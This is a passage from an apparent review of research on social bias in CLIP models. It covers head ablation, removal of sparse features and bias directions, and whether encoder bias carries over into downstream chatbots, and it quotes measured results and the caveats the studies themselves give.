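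There is less evidence about the groups linked to the most troubling neurons. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) cites an earlier audit, So-B-IT, in which CLIP disproportionately associated Muslim, Black and immigrant identities with toxic descriptions. This is consistent with the links found in the terrorism and immigration neurons. But none of these studies switched off either neuron to see whether CLIP's decisions changed, and none tested a working content-moderation system.

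The bias could also lie in the text encoder, which turns "doctor" and "nurse" into the directions that CLIP compares with the picture. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) retrained the two encoders separately to reduce CLIP's gender gap. Retraining only the image encoder eliminated the gap on one test and reduced it to 0.08 on another, where retraining both reduced it to 0.07. This suggests the image encoder contributes most of the bias, although a retrained image encoder might also learn to compensate for a biased text encoder.

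### Switching off heads

Yasser and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. They compared each head's average output for an occupation with text descriptions of the occupation and of gender, then selected four heads in the last layers whose output matched a particular gender description. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the embedding with its average over all the photographs.

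| Photographs of doctors (%) | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Men, original model | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| Women, original model | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| Men, four heads ablated | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Women, four heads ablated | 29.6 | 55.3 |

One head in the final layer accounted for most of the change. The ablation halved the gap in "nurse" labels, but the model still labeled most female doctors as nurses.

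To measure bias across all labels, the researchers used Cramér's V. For two genders and *N* photographs it is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/N}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts of each label depart from what they would be if gender made no difference. V is 0 when men and women get each label equally often, and 1 when they never get the same label. For doctors it fell from 0.40 to 0.21. Over all the occupations with significant gender differences, it fell only from 0.381 to 0.362.

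Ablating random heads from the same layers left the average at 0.381. This comparison favours the selected heads, though, because the researchers tried 2,400 pairs of selection thresholds and kept the pair that reduced V most on the test photographs, but did not optimise the choice of random heads in this way.

Overall accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model labelled more of them as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it. Ablation also did little to reduce age bias. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, though the size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 29 older guards. Ablating three heads selected for age did not help the model recognise the older guards.

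Yeo and colleagues achieved larger reductions by ablating heads that carry gender and strengthening features of the right occupation in other heads. The average gap in the ten worst occupations fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points in a base-size model and from 54.7 to 18.0 in a large one. They chose these ten for their large original gaps, so the change across all 152 occupations is a fairer measure. That change was smaller, from 16.3 to 9.4 points in the base-size model.

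Another test used ablation alone, on searches such as "a photo of a criminal person". Among the top 1,000 faces, the more common gender's average share fell from roughly 68% to 59% in the base-size model, but only from about 68% to 65% in the large model.

### Removing features and directions

Sparse features allow finer edits to the encoder than whole heads do. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a base-size CLIP and selected those that differed most between pictures of men and women. They compared switching these features off with using them to build a single direction and removing it from the original embedding. In the table, lower skew means the gender mix of retrieved pictures is closer to that of the whole collection. The second column shows how well CLIP identifies hair colour in the group where it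 does worst, and a score of 0.5 is equal to guessing.

| Edit | Gender skew | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Features switched off | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Direction removed | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Direction removed, adjusted to protect accuracy | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Switching the features off nearly halved the skew but left accuracy on the hair-colour test close to guessing. Some of this loss may come from replacing the embedding with the dictionary's imperfect reconstruction. The adjusted version preserved accuracy but reduced the skew by only 30%. It also works only for attributes with two values, and each new encoder needs its own dictionary. The researchers did not test whether reducing one bias strengthens another.

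Gender information is spread widely over CLIP's embedding. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined an older method that replaces the coordinates most predictive of gender with neutral values. After the method replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates, a linear probe could still identify gender 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before. This is consistent with CLIP's training, which gives individual coordinates no special meaning.

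Their alternative trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. If $u_1,\dots,u_r$ are the perpendicular directions found this way, the edited embedding is

$$x' = x - \sum_{k=1}^{r}(x\cdot u_k)\,u_k$$

plus a constant that is the same for every image. Removing five directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 67.7%, and removing ten lowered it to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. But the categories overlap. Removing ten directions for age lowered accuracy on gender to 55.5% and on race from 71.4% to 30.8%.

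Removing directions changed the model's decisions less than it changed the probe results. In a base-size CLIP, removing five directions reduced the average gap between groups on an occupation test from 11.6 to 9.9 points and lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 51.3%. The edit does not remove cues such as clothing or background, which may still differ between pictures of people in different groups.

The measured loss in performance also varies between studies. When Zhao and colleagues applied the older coordinate method to a CLIP ResNet-50, accuracy fell by about one point. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports a larger drop for the same method and type of encoder, from 59.2 to 50.8 on a score that gives every occupation equal weight. The largest gender gap shrank only from 48.9 to 47.2.

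### Does the bias return in later use?

OpenAI expected CLIP's biases to remain whether developers fine-tuned the model or used it zero-shot. The audits support this for zero-shot use, but the evidence is less clear when developers build CLIP into a larger system.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model by training a small network between the two, leaving both models unchanged. They then measured bias in the systems' captions and answers. In 28 comparisons, they found no statistically significant relationship between a CLIP model's bias and the bias of the finished system.

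The strongest correlation was 0.61. With only ten models, a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The researchers suggest that training to fit the same language model makes the image representations converge. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994. A less biased CLIP may therefore not produce a less biased chatbot, and all ten chatbots could still have ended up with the same prejudice.

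The result also depends on which pictures researchers use to measure bias. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. An encoder that looks fair on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular use.

Ramos and colleagues did not test encoders edited to reduce bias, but there are reasons to expect that some edits would not last. After Zhao and colleagues removed five directions, a probe could still identify gender more often than by guessing, so a classifier trained later on the same embeddings could learn to use the remaining gender information. The head ablation by Yasser and colleagues changes only the final embedding, so it would not affect a chatbot such as LLaVA, which uses the vectors of the image patches instead.
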